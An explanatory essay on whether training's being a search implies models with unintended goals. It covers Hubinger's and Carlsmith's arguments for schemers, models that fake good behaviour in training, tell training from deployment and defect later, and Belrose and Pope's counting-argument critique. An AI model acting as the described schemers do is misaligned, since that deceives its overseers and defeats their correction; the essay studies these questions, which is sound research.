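# Does the fact that training is a search tell us which models it will find?

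## Training as search, and the prior and posterior over trained models

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Engineers start with random values and run a training procedure, nearly always a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the values in small steps until the network's outputs come close to those in a collection of examples. Researchers often call training a search because it moves through possible parameter settings towards ones that fit the examples more closely.

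AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some researchers in the field infer from the fact that training is a search that it will probably find capable models with goals their makers never intended. Others reply that this inference needs a probability distribution over trained models, and that nobody has established one. The dispute draws on optimisation and Bayesian statistics, and the basics of each are simple enough to work through by hand.

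### One step of training

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write a network as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters together. The largest networks of the time had over 100 billion of them. Parameter space is the set of all possible values of θ, and a single point in it fixes everything the network will do. Training starts at a point that the engineers draw at random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on the training examples; lower is better. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

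θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (gradient of the loss at θ(old))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. SGD follows the same rule but computes the loss on a new small random batch of examples at each step, which takes far less computation than using the whole data set.

A network with two parameters is enough to show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its only training example has input (1, 1) and desired output 4, and the loss is half the squared error. If both parameters start at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 8. The gradient is −4 for each parameter, so with η = 0.1 both rise to 0.4, the output becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to 5.12. After enough repetitions, both parameters settle at 2 and the loss is zero. If the parameters start at (3, 0) instead, the same rule raises both by equal amounts until they reach (3.5, 0.5), where the loss is again zero. Both trained networks output 4 for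 the training example, but for the input (1, 0), which was not in the training data, the first outputs 2 and the second 3.5.

Any pair of numbers that adds up to 4 would have worked equally well. Roberts and Yaida make the same point about wide networks, which have a continuum of best settings. Where a run ends depends on the random start, the learning algorithm and choices such as the learning rate. Roberts and Yaida also show that a small enough step of plain gradient descent lowers the training loss. The loss on examples outside the training set can still go up.

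One cruder way to look for a network that fits is to draw complete settings of the parameters independently at random, test each and discard the failures. Another is to list every candidate, score them all and take the best. Both are impractical at any realistic size. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied networks with just seven binary inputs. There are 2^128 yes-or-no functions of such inputs, about 3 × 10^38, and the 100 million random networks they drew for each plot could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

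SGD doesn't need a lucky guess or a list of every model, because the gradient at the current point shows which direction lowers the loss. But it only ever has one candidate at a time. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post on why it is hard to rule out trained models with goals of their own, describes deep learning as searching "by following a gradient rather than by explicitly comparing options". He adds that practitioners often do not want the lowest loss. They may stop a run early because a network that fits the training examples a little less closely often does better on new ones. So training is a search in a fairly loose sense, and a model that would score perfectly may be one that no run of SGD ever reaches.

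### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics offers a standard way to say how far data should favour one candidate over another. The prior is how probable each model is before one takes the training data into account. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if a given model were the right one. The posterior is how probable each model is once the data are in. Bayes' rule gets the posterior by multiplying prior and likelihood and dividing by the overall probability of the data. When one compares two models, A and B, that last number is the same for both and drops out:

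P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

In this odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the ratio of the likelihoods times the prior odds. If models A and B fit the training data equally well, that ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however large the data set is. Roberts and Yaida treat the loss as minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so two models with equal loss on the training data have equal likelihood.

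A small case shows how much this leaves open. A Boolean function of two inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four possible inputs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions. Let the training data give output 0 on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Fourteen of the sixteen functions get at least one of these wrong. Two survive:

| Input | Output in the data | "Always 0" | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
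| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 0 | 1 |

Someone who thought the two equally probable beforehand should still think so, and someone who thought "always 0" was nine times as probable as AND should still put 90% on "always 0" and 10% on AND.

Learning that somebody found the function by searching changes neither pair of odds. An exhaustive search could go through the sixteen output columns in order, from 0000 and 0001 up to 1111, and stop at the first one that fits. It would return "always 0". The same search run from 1111 downwards would return AND. Both searches would find a fitting function wherever one existed. The order of the list determines which of the two remaining functions is returned, so knowing only that there was a search doesn't help predict the result.

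Any successful search raises the probability of the surviving functions relative to the fourteen that failed. With an even prior over all sixteen functions, the probability of AND rises from 1/16 to 1/2, an eightfold gain, and the probability of "always 0" rises by the same amount. Someone who looked only at AND might mistakenly conclude from this rise that the search favors it.

Statisticians say that the data underdetermine the model when more than one candidate fits all of the data. For example, a Boolean function of seven variables has 128 possible inputs. Each newly labelled input halves the number of functions that still fit, but after 100 labels, 2^28 functions (about 268 million) still fit the training data perfectly.

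People who train models with SGD usually don't specify a prior. Roberts and Yaida point out that plain minimisation of the loss involves a distribution over starting points but no prior, though the common penalty on large parameters acts as one. Demski remarks that in machine learning the prior and the search tend to blend into "inductive bias", meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one of several models that fit the data equally well. So when people discuss the posterior of a trained network, they are usually asking whether some prior, updated on the same data, would give roughly the same distribution of models as SGD does, and how closely the two match has to be measured.

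An obvious candidate for that prior is how often random parameters compute each function, and we have no reason to expect those frequencies to be equal. Take a single artificial neuron that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and draw the three parameters independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The neuron then computes "always 0" about nineteen times as often as AND. The 1:1 odds in the example were therefore an assumption, and they would be a poor choice of prior for this neuron.

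### Models that differ in what they are after

Models with different goals can also behave alike in training, and the difference between them matters more than whether a network has learnt AND. A commenter on Demski's post gives the example of a network trained to get a high score in Pac-Man. A model that looks for ways to get a high score will do well, and so will a model that looks for ways to make paperclips and pursues a high score as a step towards making them. If the two play equally well in training, the likelihoods cancel, as they did for AND and "always 0".

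The same commenter would be astonished to open up the trained network and find that it computed billions of digits of π and contained no knowledge of Pac-Man. That reaction seems right, because the training signal rules out the π machine, along with nearly everything else in parameter space. But the signal leaves the odds between the two players at their prior value.

A model is goal-directed if its behaviour is well explained by saying that it chooses actions for their outcomes. It need not plan ahead or weigh alternatives. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference.

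A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Demski takes the idea from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and complains that "internal search" is too vague a phrase to prove anything about. "Search" can now refer to either the training procedure or what the trained network does when it runs. The fact that training is a search does not imply that the trained model performs one. For example, the exhaustive search over sixteen functions found AND, which does not search for anything.

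A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to a goal its trainers did not intend. The paperclip-maker that plays excellent Pac-Man would be one. The version that worries people most fakes good behaviour so that it can get power later.

### Three separate claims

Much of the debate runs together three claims that need quite different support.

That training is a search is close to a plain description of the algorithm, if one allows for habits like early stopping.

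We can also safely say that this search induces a distribution over trained models. The starting point is random, as are the batches in SGD, so training the same architecture on the same data a thousand times would produce a thousand networks, with some kinds more common than others. Knowing that this distribution exists doesn't tell us which kinds are more common. A main aim of Roberts and Yaida's book is to calculate the distribution from the learning algorithm and the training data.

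To say that the distribution favours models with a certain kind of goal is to make a claim about its shape. This claim might be true, but it needs either a premise about the prior or about how SGD in particular moves through parameter space, or evidence from trained networks. The two weaker claims provide neither, since both would also hold if training favoured models with exactly the goals their makers wanted.

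Demski's own short argument makes a more careful claim on this point than some similar arguments do. He writes that a rich space of models contains mesa-optimisers, even if they take up a small fraction of it. A powerful search narrows the output down to the few models that score very well, and he expects some mesa-optimisers to be among them. He concludes that there is a chance of getting one, which follows if the search can reach those models. The premises don't show that this is probable, for the same reason that AND's eightfold gain didn't show that AND would beat "always 0".

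### Who disagrees about what

Part of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Demski wants a strong reason to think that training will not produce misaligned mesa-optimisers, ones with goals that differ from what their makers want, and he sees the lack of such a reason as the core of the problem. A critic in the comments objected that without some positive case for expecting them, this was "privileging the hypothesis", or singling out one possibility before any evidence favours it. Demski agreed that a positive case was needed and gave the broadest one, which is that such models are in the search space and would score well, so why not expect them? The two positions are closer than they look, because someone who has to certify a system as safe can reasonably worry about a possibility that nobody has ruled out, but forecasting what training will produce requires odds.

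The disagreement is sharper over the odds themselves. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of his 2023 report on schemers, Carlsmith allows that the path of training may not matter. If SGD favours one class of model over another and can reach it, enough training will produce a model of that class whatever happened along the way. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack an argument they treat as central to Carlsmith's report, that schemers are likely because so many different goals could lead a model to scheme. They argue that the number of possible schemers is no evidence about what training will produce.

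Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly objects that their case does not rest on evidence. These critics can all accept that training is a search, but they dispute whether anyone has good grounds for the odds that the pessimistic conclusion requires.

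## The case that search tends to find models with unintended goals

Researchers who expect training to produce models with unintended goals all start from the fact that training can score a model only by what it does. They have tried to estimate the odds of such goals by counting possible goals, by measuring the length of the program each goal needs, and by guessing how precisely a goal has to match human values.

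### Training scores outputs

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the criterion that training uses to score models the base objective. The mesa-objective is a mesa-optimiser's own internal objective. If the mesa-optimiser plans perfectly, training amounts to one maximisation wrapped around another:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

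Here π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and E is the expected value. The first part picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective, and the second part picks the policy that does best on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the score on the base objective only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

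Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things would earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would go to the furniture instead of a door. They call a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if its objective still agrees with the base objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data.

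A few blue doors in the training mazes would fix this, but more varied data doesn't always help. Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, the lamp comes on ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. A person could work out from the timing of the rewards that the light earns them. Training can't use that clue to separate the two agents, because it compares their behavior, which is the same.

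Hubinger and colleagues generalise from cases like these. They argue that when the training environment can't distinguish between many objectives, each wrong one gives a mesa-optimiser a way to be pseudo-aligned, so most mesa-optimisers that score well will be pseudo-aligned. This is hard to fault as a claim about the list of possible objectives, but using it to predict what training will find requires assuming that training lands on the indistinguishable objectives about equally often, or at least doesn't strongly favour the right one. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to outcomes when nothing is known to favour any of them. Hubinger and colleagues don't defend an even distribution, and they say that nobody has a complete theory of what makes a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned.

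"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives reasons to think that training favours unintended goals, in which case treating all the candidate models as equally likely would overestimate the chance of finding the intended goal. If training favours models with short descriptions, a larger set of pseudo-aligned objectives is more likely to include a short one. The paper predicts that in most cases several pseudo-aligned models will be simpler than any robustly aligned one. It gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a human who cared about spreading genes would have needed an inborn model of it. Food and pain are tied directly to the senses, so a brain needs only much shorter descriptions of them.

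A penalty on computing time may also favour unintended goals. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a penalty might therefore make mesa-optimisers rarer but make those that do arise more likely to pursue proxies. They offer the comparison with evolution as an illustration and warn that it won't stand up to close scrutiny.

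A more general version of this reasoning is probably the strongest. The base objective takes up a tiny part of the space of possible objectives. Suppose that training favours something besides closeness to the base objective, such as short or fast programs. Some other objective will then probably fit that bias better, because there are so many others. This argument works without knowing what the bias is, but it does assume that the bias has little to do with the intended goal. If training tended to favour goals built from whatever it had rewarded most often, the intended goal would have an advantage over the alternatives, however many there were.

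### Two planners that differ in one part

Hubinger put the argument about short descriptions into symbols in 2021, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a learner that asks a human for help when its plausible models disagree. A sceptical commenter had asked him for a simple mathematical model of his reasoning. He described two agents:

M_deceptive(x) = the action a that maximises E[Σ U_deceptive(s_i) | a]

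M_aligned(x) = the action a that maximises E[Σ U_aligned(s_i) | a]

The agent observes x and considers actions, each of which leads to a series of states of the world s_i. The utility function U gives every state a number for how good it is, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected total utility. Both agents predict and plan in the same way and differ only in U.

The description length of a thing, written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity. A program for either agent has a part that predicts and plans, of some length c, and a part that computes U. So K(M) is roughly c + K(U) for each agent, and when one length is subtracted from the other, c drops out:

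K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive)

Hubinger then argues that the right-hand side is large. Almost any U_deceptive will produce good behaviour in training, because an agent that wants something else and understands its situation will choose to behave well for now, so U_deceptive can be very short. An agent that behaves well without deception has to want the right thing, so U_aligned must contain the full objective, which is likely to be long if it is one people would be happy to see an AI achieve.

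To get from lengths to odds, one needs a prior. The universal prior gives each program a weight of two to the power of minus its length. The two agents behave alike in training, so their likelihoods cancel, and what remains is

P(deceptive) / P(aligned) ≈ 2^(K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive))

The deceptive agent is about a thousand times as probable if U_aligned is 10 bits longer, and about 10^30 times as probable if it is 100 bits longer.

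Hubinger thinks that SGD is more like a search for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, the single model with the highest posterior probability, than a draw from the whole posterior. On that view, a one-bit advantage over every other model would be enough for a model to be selected, since the search always returns the top model. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* also compared finding a neural network to searching for a MAP estimate. He was discussing an idealised Bayesian predictor, and he thought there was a significant probability that the treacherous hypotheses outweigh the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more in the predictor's prior.

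The commenter who had asked for the model agreed that it explains how an agent can go wrong when its circumstances change. The commenter proposed drawing the training environments from the same distribution as the real one, so that a deceptive agent could never tell when to stop pretending. Hubinger replied that it is probably impossible to keep a competitive AI system from telling training and deployment apart.

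In a 2022 talk called *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compared three kinds of model that would all score well in training, and named them after figures from Christian history. A model like Jesus Christ has the right goals built in. One like Martin Luther has the goal of following a text and looks up what the text requires. One like Blaise Pascal obeys because obedience serves some other goal it has. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, explains that the talk's toy analysis adds up the complexity of each model's world model, optimisation procedure and goal, and lets only the goal vary. In that analysis, the Pascal-like models have the widest choice of goals and so the best chance of having a simple one.

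### What it costs to point at a goal

A weak point in this analysis is the claim that the aligned model must carry the full objective in its goal. A schemer needs a representation of what its trainers count as good behaviour in order to fake it, so both models contain a description of the intended goal in their world model. The aligned model's goal could simply point to that description. The relevant measure is therefore how many bits the goal takes once the world model is in place, as Hubinger accepted in later work with others.

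Carlsmith roughly estimates how many more parameters a model would need to represent a non-scheming goal than a schemer's goal. If a network with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes about a million parameters. Even if the model had to store a concept a second time to use it as a goal, the copy would take up only about a millionth of the network. A pointer to the existing concept should take far fewer parameters. If the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing at the simplest non-scheming goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest schemer's goal, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith expects the details of this estimate to be tricky and doesn't try to work them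 out.

How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on the prior. Carlsmith's preferred explanation for why SGD would favour simplicity is that parameters saved on one task can be used to get more reward on another, and 50 parameters out of a trillion would add almost no reward. Under the universal prior, the same 50 bits give odds of 2^50, about 10^15 to one, in favour of the schemer. People who agree on every description length in the toy model can therefore still disagree completely about what training will produce, because they disagree about how much each bit matters to SGD. The argument for the schemer holds only if real training applies the universal prior's exponential penalty or works like a MAP search, in which any advantage wins.

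Defenders of the simplicity argument can reply that a stored concept of the training objective is bound to be slightly wrong, and that a model that points to it will repeat its mistakes. A schemer can instead work out what will score well in each situation, so it may do better. How much better depends on the time and memory it has for thinking. But the schemer also has to reason from "I want paperclips" to "so I should score well today" and keep checking whether the time has come to defect. The toy model leaves out the computation this reasoning takes, and Carlsmith points out that the reasoning might need extra parameters too.

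The length of the intended goal also depends on the training task. Hubinger and co-authors have suggested that the goal of predicting the next piece of text ("minimise next-token prediction error") is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is partly why Hubinger is comparatively hopeful about the first phase of training a language model, which consists of such prediction. His argument is stronger when people train a model to act on something as complex as human values.

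Taken literally, the argument also implies that if training selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up trying to maximize hydrogen, although hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this would happen, and in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training. But if goals that were prominent in training are simpler for the model to adopt, that helps the intended goal too, since few things are more prominent in training than what it rewards.

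### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

A counting argument infers from "more of the candidates have this property" that training will probably yield a model with the property. Carlsmith prefers to let the count stand by itself, without a theory of simplicity, though under some priors the two approaches come to much the same thing. His example is again a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards a model for the consequences of its actions. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument goes as follows:

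1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It might want gold coins, or something that closely tracks gold coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So there are, in some sense, more schemers that score well than non-schemers that score well.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

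The argument depends heavily on the proviso in the second premise. In the usual story, a schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goals and it can act on them later. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts pretending, so its goals might keep changing. The benefit might also be too small or too unlikely to justify the pretence. If scheming works only for a few unusual goals, the class of schemers is smaller and the counting argument is much weaker.

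The third step needs a measure, a rule that assigns weight to sets of models, because the space of possible goals seems to be infinite and "more" has no obvious meaning in an infinite space. Carlsmith says he uses "count" loosely to stand for such a measure. He adds that a literal count would be possible, because a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings.

He doesn't take the fourth step. On its most natural reading, it assumes that SGD is equally likely to select each individual model that scores well. He doesn't see why this should be a good approximation, since schemers differ from other models in ways that might affect which ones SGD selects. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, treating every restaurant as equally likely implies that Bob probably ate Chinese food. But if Bob prefers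 Mexican food, he'll go to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might do better to spread the probability over cuisines instead. The number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because a cuisine with more restaurants offers more variety in quality.

Carlsmith also worries that counting leaves out how strongly training selects. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, and people build cars anyway. He imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal of any other kind. If a step of gradient descent can cut the set of remaining goals in half, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. (He got the last figure from a quick conversation with a friend, and he made up the ratio.)

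The arithmetic is right, but the halvings have to apply mainly to schemers. A step that removes half of the schemers and half of the other models leaves their ratio unchanged. So the example helps only if schemers do a little worse. Carlsmith thinks they plausibly do, because they spend effort reasoning about their long-term plans. He thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs whatever they gain from simpler goals.

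Carlsmith does find what he calls the hazy counting argument persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, at least if scheming is a good strategy, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong additional reason to think training won't select a schemer. The argument still depends on the number of ways. Carlsmith wouldn't say the same about a model that plays along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, since that would require one peculiar goal.

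He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and even wonders whether schemers seem plausible to him mainly because the people around him talk about them so much. The argument assumes much less about the prior than an even distribution over models. It requires only that SGD not favor other kinds of model so strongly that the chance of getting a schemer is negligible, and we don't know that SGD favors them that strongly.

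The conclusion is weaker too. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a coherently goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He says the number is a gut estimate. An even distribution and a ratio of 2^100 would have put the probability at almost exactly 100%. Because the estimate assumes that the model is goal-directed, it doesn't apply to trained models in general.

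Carlsmith mentions a related argument by Mark Xu, based on counting motives within a model. A powerful model will pursue many things, most of them as means to something else. Conversely, most models that pursue any given objective will pursue it as a means. A model that reliably seeks high reward would then probably want it as a means to some further goal. This is again an inference from a count to a probability, and it holds only if SGD is no more likely to produce a model that values reward for its own sake than the count suggests.

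### How precisely the goal has to match

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ronny Fernandez discussed the most extreme numbers in this debate in a chat they later published. They considered the chance of "alignment by default", in which people train a model to perform well without trying to give it good goals, and it ends up with good goals anyway. Fernandez said he used to put this chance at about 2^-10000, and he still thought he could defend such a figure for a search over Python programs.

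As Soares understood it, the figure came from description length. If it takes 10,000 bits to specify human values, a program drawn at random will contain them about once in 2^10000 draws. Fernandez has also made the argument qualitatively on Twitter. He thinks ideal agency has a short description and human values do not, so there are many ways to build a general intelligence but few that we would be happy with.

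Soares thought the 10,000-bit figure measured the wrong quantity. He said the relevant number is how many bits it takes to specify human values given the training observations, not given Python's standard library. That number could be far smaller, because a model that has learnt to predict much of what people write already contains a lot of information about what they value, and only the remainder has to come from luck. The pointer objection to Hubinger's toy model is the same correction, and Soares made it despite being one of the leading pessimists.

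He still guessed that the remainder was large. He could think of enough other ways for a model to perform well that there might be about 33 "knobs", each with about 10 settings. All of the knobs have to be set correctly before the AI does anything valuable with the resources it controls. That makes 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110, and he put the chance of alignment by default at 2^-100 or less.

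A critic in the comments found this absurd because Fernandez had just abandoned an estimate that was off by thousands of orders of magnitude, and he and Soares had then produced another number of the same kind instead of distrusting the method. Soares answered that his betting odds were nowhere near 2^-100 and that he seriously doubted Fernandez's had ever been near 2^-10000. Both numbers described what follows inside a simple model. He gave several reasons why the model might mislead: any attempt at alignment changes the situation, the knobs might be correlated, and the chance that he was wrong about the biases of SGD was greater than 2^-100.

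The possible correlation matters a great deal because the tiny probability comes from multiplying the chances for 33 separate knobs. If learning human concepts set most of the knobs correctly at once, only a few factors would be left to multiply. Another commenter suggested that training on language might do roughly this, by limiting a model to ways of thinking that people would recognise.

Soares said he had wanted to find out where he and Fernandez disagreed about two quantities: the number of possible computer programs, weighted by length, and the number of possible trained models, weighted by how accessible each is to SGD. Nobody in the exchange had a formula for the second weighting. One commenter instead proposed training many models and comparing how they behave on new inputs. The more their behavior differs, the more ways there are of doing well in training.

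In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case again without the exponents. They argue that there are many ways to perform well in training and very few of them involve caring about what humans care about, so an AI that performs well will almost certainly want something else. Their claim is broader than Carlsmith's because it covers every kind of unintended goal and doesn't depend on deception. They are also much more confident. Carlsmith's 25% leaves open the possibility that training disfavors schemers, but Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule out a strong bias in training towards human-like goals, because a strong enough bias would outweigh any number of alternatives.

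## The case that counting possible models proves nothing

Training has at least one bias strong enough to outweigh an enormous number of alternatives. Networks that fit their training examples usually do well on new ones too, even though far more functions fit the same examples but fail on new ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope build on this fact in their February 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that if Carlsmith's strict counting argument were sound, the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add.

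### A parallel argument about overfitting

A network overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope take the strict counting argument and put overfitting in the place of scheming:

1. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function on inputs it hasn't seen.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on those inputs.
3. So there are, in some sense, more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
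4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

Many people used to believe something like this. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which illustrates the worry with polynomials. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass exactly through every data point, and almost all of them predict the next point very badly.

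Their example is adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 1.1 × 10^430,100,828, possible functions from problems to answers. The training set contains 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right.

Belrose and Pope tried to compute what share of the functions that fit the training data would also get more than half of the unseen problems right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. The share can still be estimated using logarithms. There are about 10^30,000,000 ways to choose which half of the problems a function gets right, and the chance that random answers are right on all of a given half is about 1 in 10^215,000,000. So roughly one fitting function in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the unseen problems right. If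 SGD were equally likely to find any function that fits, nobody would ever see a network learn addition this way.

In the example, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on training sets of 144 to 1,008 problems. Its performance on new problems began to improve much faster with extra data at about 415 problems. For the runs with 992 problems, they plotted the average loss on new problems rather than the share of sums the networks got right. Going from 144 problems to 1,008 lowers the exponent in the number of functions that fit the training data by less than 4,000, out of 430 million. Judging by the count alone, we would therefore expect failure both below and above 415 problems, and would have no reason to expect a threshold.

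The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can express more functions that fail on new data. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, if engineers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the network's width. They conclude that SGD does not draw anything like evenly from the functions that fit the training data.

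### Networks that fit the data and fail

One could save the counting argument by supposing that real networks can't represent the bad functions in the first place. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland had already tested this. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" the loss function so that it rewarded a network for getting new examples wrong:

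loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p on the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) on the poison set

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and the poison set contains more examples from the same source. The first term is small when the network classifies the training examples correctly, and the second is small when it is confidently wrong about the poison examples. The factor β sets the balance between them. A network with enough parameters can bring both terms close to zero.

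The best-known result comes from a toy problem, the "Swiss roll", in which a network sorts points into two classes. Huang and colleagues ran ordinary SGD and saved the network after every tenth pass through the data. They then trained each saved network on the poisoned loss and easily found a bad network close to it. All the bad networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended at a network that fit the training data perfectly and scored 98.5% on the test data.

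They repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers with a much larger network. The ordinary and poisoned versions had the same architecture and starting weights, and both got 100% on the training data. On test data, the ordinary one got 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. So networks can represent the bad functions, and in the toy problem SGD passed close to such functions throughout training.

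Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. They measured the low-loss region of parameter space around each trained network by moving in 3,000 random directions until the loss reached 0.1. The regions around good networks were wider, and small differences in width become huge differences in volume when there are many dimensions. In a network with 100,000 parameters, a region 26% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume. For the house numbers, they estimated that the volumes differed by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. A search that moves around parameter space at random would then almost never end up in a bad region.

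This explanation also relies on counting, but of parameter settings instead of functions. If it is right, networks that generalise are more numerous when counted by parameter settings, which is the count relevant to SGD, and someone who had counted this way would have predicted the result. The experiment is strong evidence against an even distribution over functions, but it gives no reason to reject counting altogether.

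Belrose has since worked on this explanation. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely random starting weights are to land near a given trained network and behave like it. In an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, the poisoned version again took up less space than the ordinary one. Scherlis and Belrose call their results "broadly consistent" with the volume explanation but say that confirming any specific version of it will take more research.

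The networks that take up the most volume don't always generalise best. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that poisoned networks typically took up less volume on two more standard image collections. They then compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. When they trained on 1% of a collection of handwritten digits, SGD found a network that generalised poorly. A network trained on the whole collection fits that 1% as well and generalises far better, but it takes up much less volume in the loss landscape of the small data set, and training on the small set never found it. As data is added, the volume of the networks that generalise poorly shrinks faster than the volume of those that generalise well, so on the image data the bias towards volume helped only when there were enough examples. Fan and colleagues also found cases in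 the Swiss roll and in modular arithmetic where SGD settled in the smaller region.

### What goes wrong with indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference. The principle gives the right answers for coins and dice, but people design those to be fair, and Belrose and Pope don't think this tells us anything about processes that nobody designed to be fair. The principle fails even for dice if one applies it to the angles at which a die could come to rest instead of its six faces, because an even spread over those angles would often leave the die balanced on a corner. It also gives every event a 50% chance if one divides the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

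The essay also refers to van Fraassen's cube factory, a standard puzzle about the principle. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is the next cube to have a side of half a foot or less? For the same cubes, the answer is 1/2 if one spreads the probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes.

The philosopher Michael Huemer writes that the usual response to such puzzles is to declare the principle false. He prefers to restrict it to the variables that are basic to the explanation. If X explains Y, he thinks we should derive Y's probabilities from X's and apply the principle, if at all, only to X. If the factory's workers set a dial for side length, length is the more basic variable and the answer is 1/2.

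Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they suspect that many people who worry about scheming hold something like it without saying so. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, Huemer's rule allows an even distribution over goals but not over behaviours. It would then block the counting argument for overfitting but not the one for schemers. Belrose and Pope reply that goals aren't more basic than behaviour, because talk of goals is a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

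Even someone who thinks that goals do explain behaviour can reject the counting argument, because a trained network's goals, if it has any, come from its starting weights, its data and the training procedure. Engineers choose the distribution from which they draw the starting weights, so there is no need to assume that all starting weights are equally likely. But nobody can calculate which goals will result.

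### From no evidence to 0.1%

The essay includes parodies of two more arguments for scheming. The first applies Carlsmith's hazy argument to overfitting, concluding that overfitting deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to doubt it. Practitioners now have such a reason, because they have a lot of evidence that networks usually generalise, and the hazy argument allows for this. Someone who had never seen a large network trained could reasonably have given overfitting substantial weight, and would have changed their mind after seeing the results.

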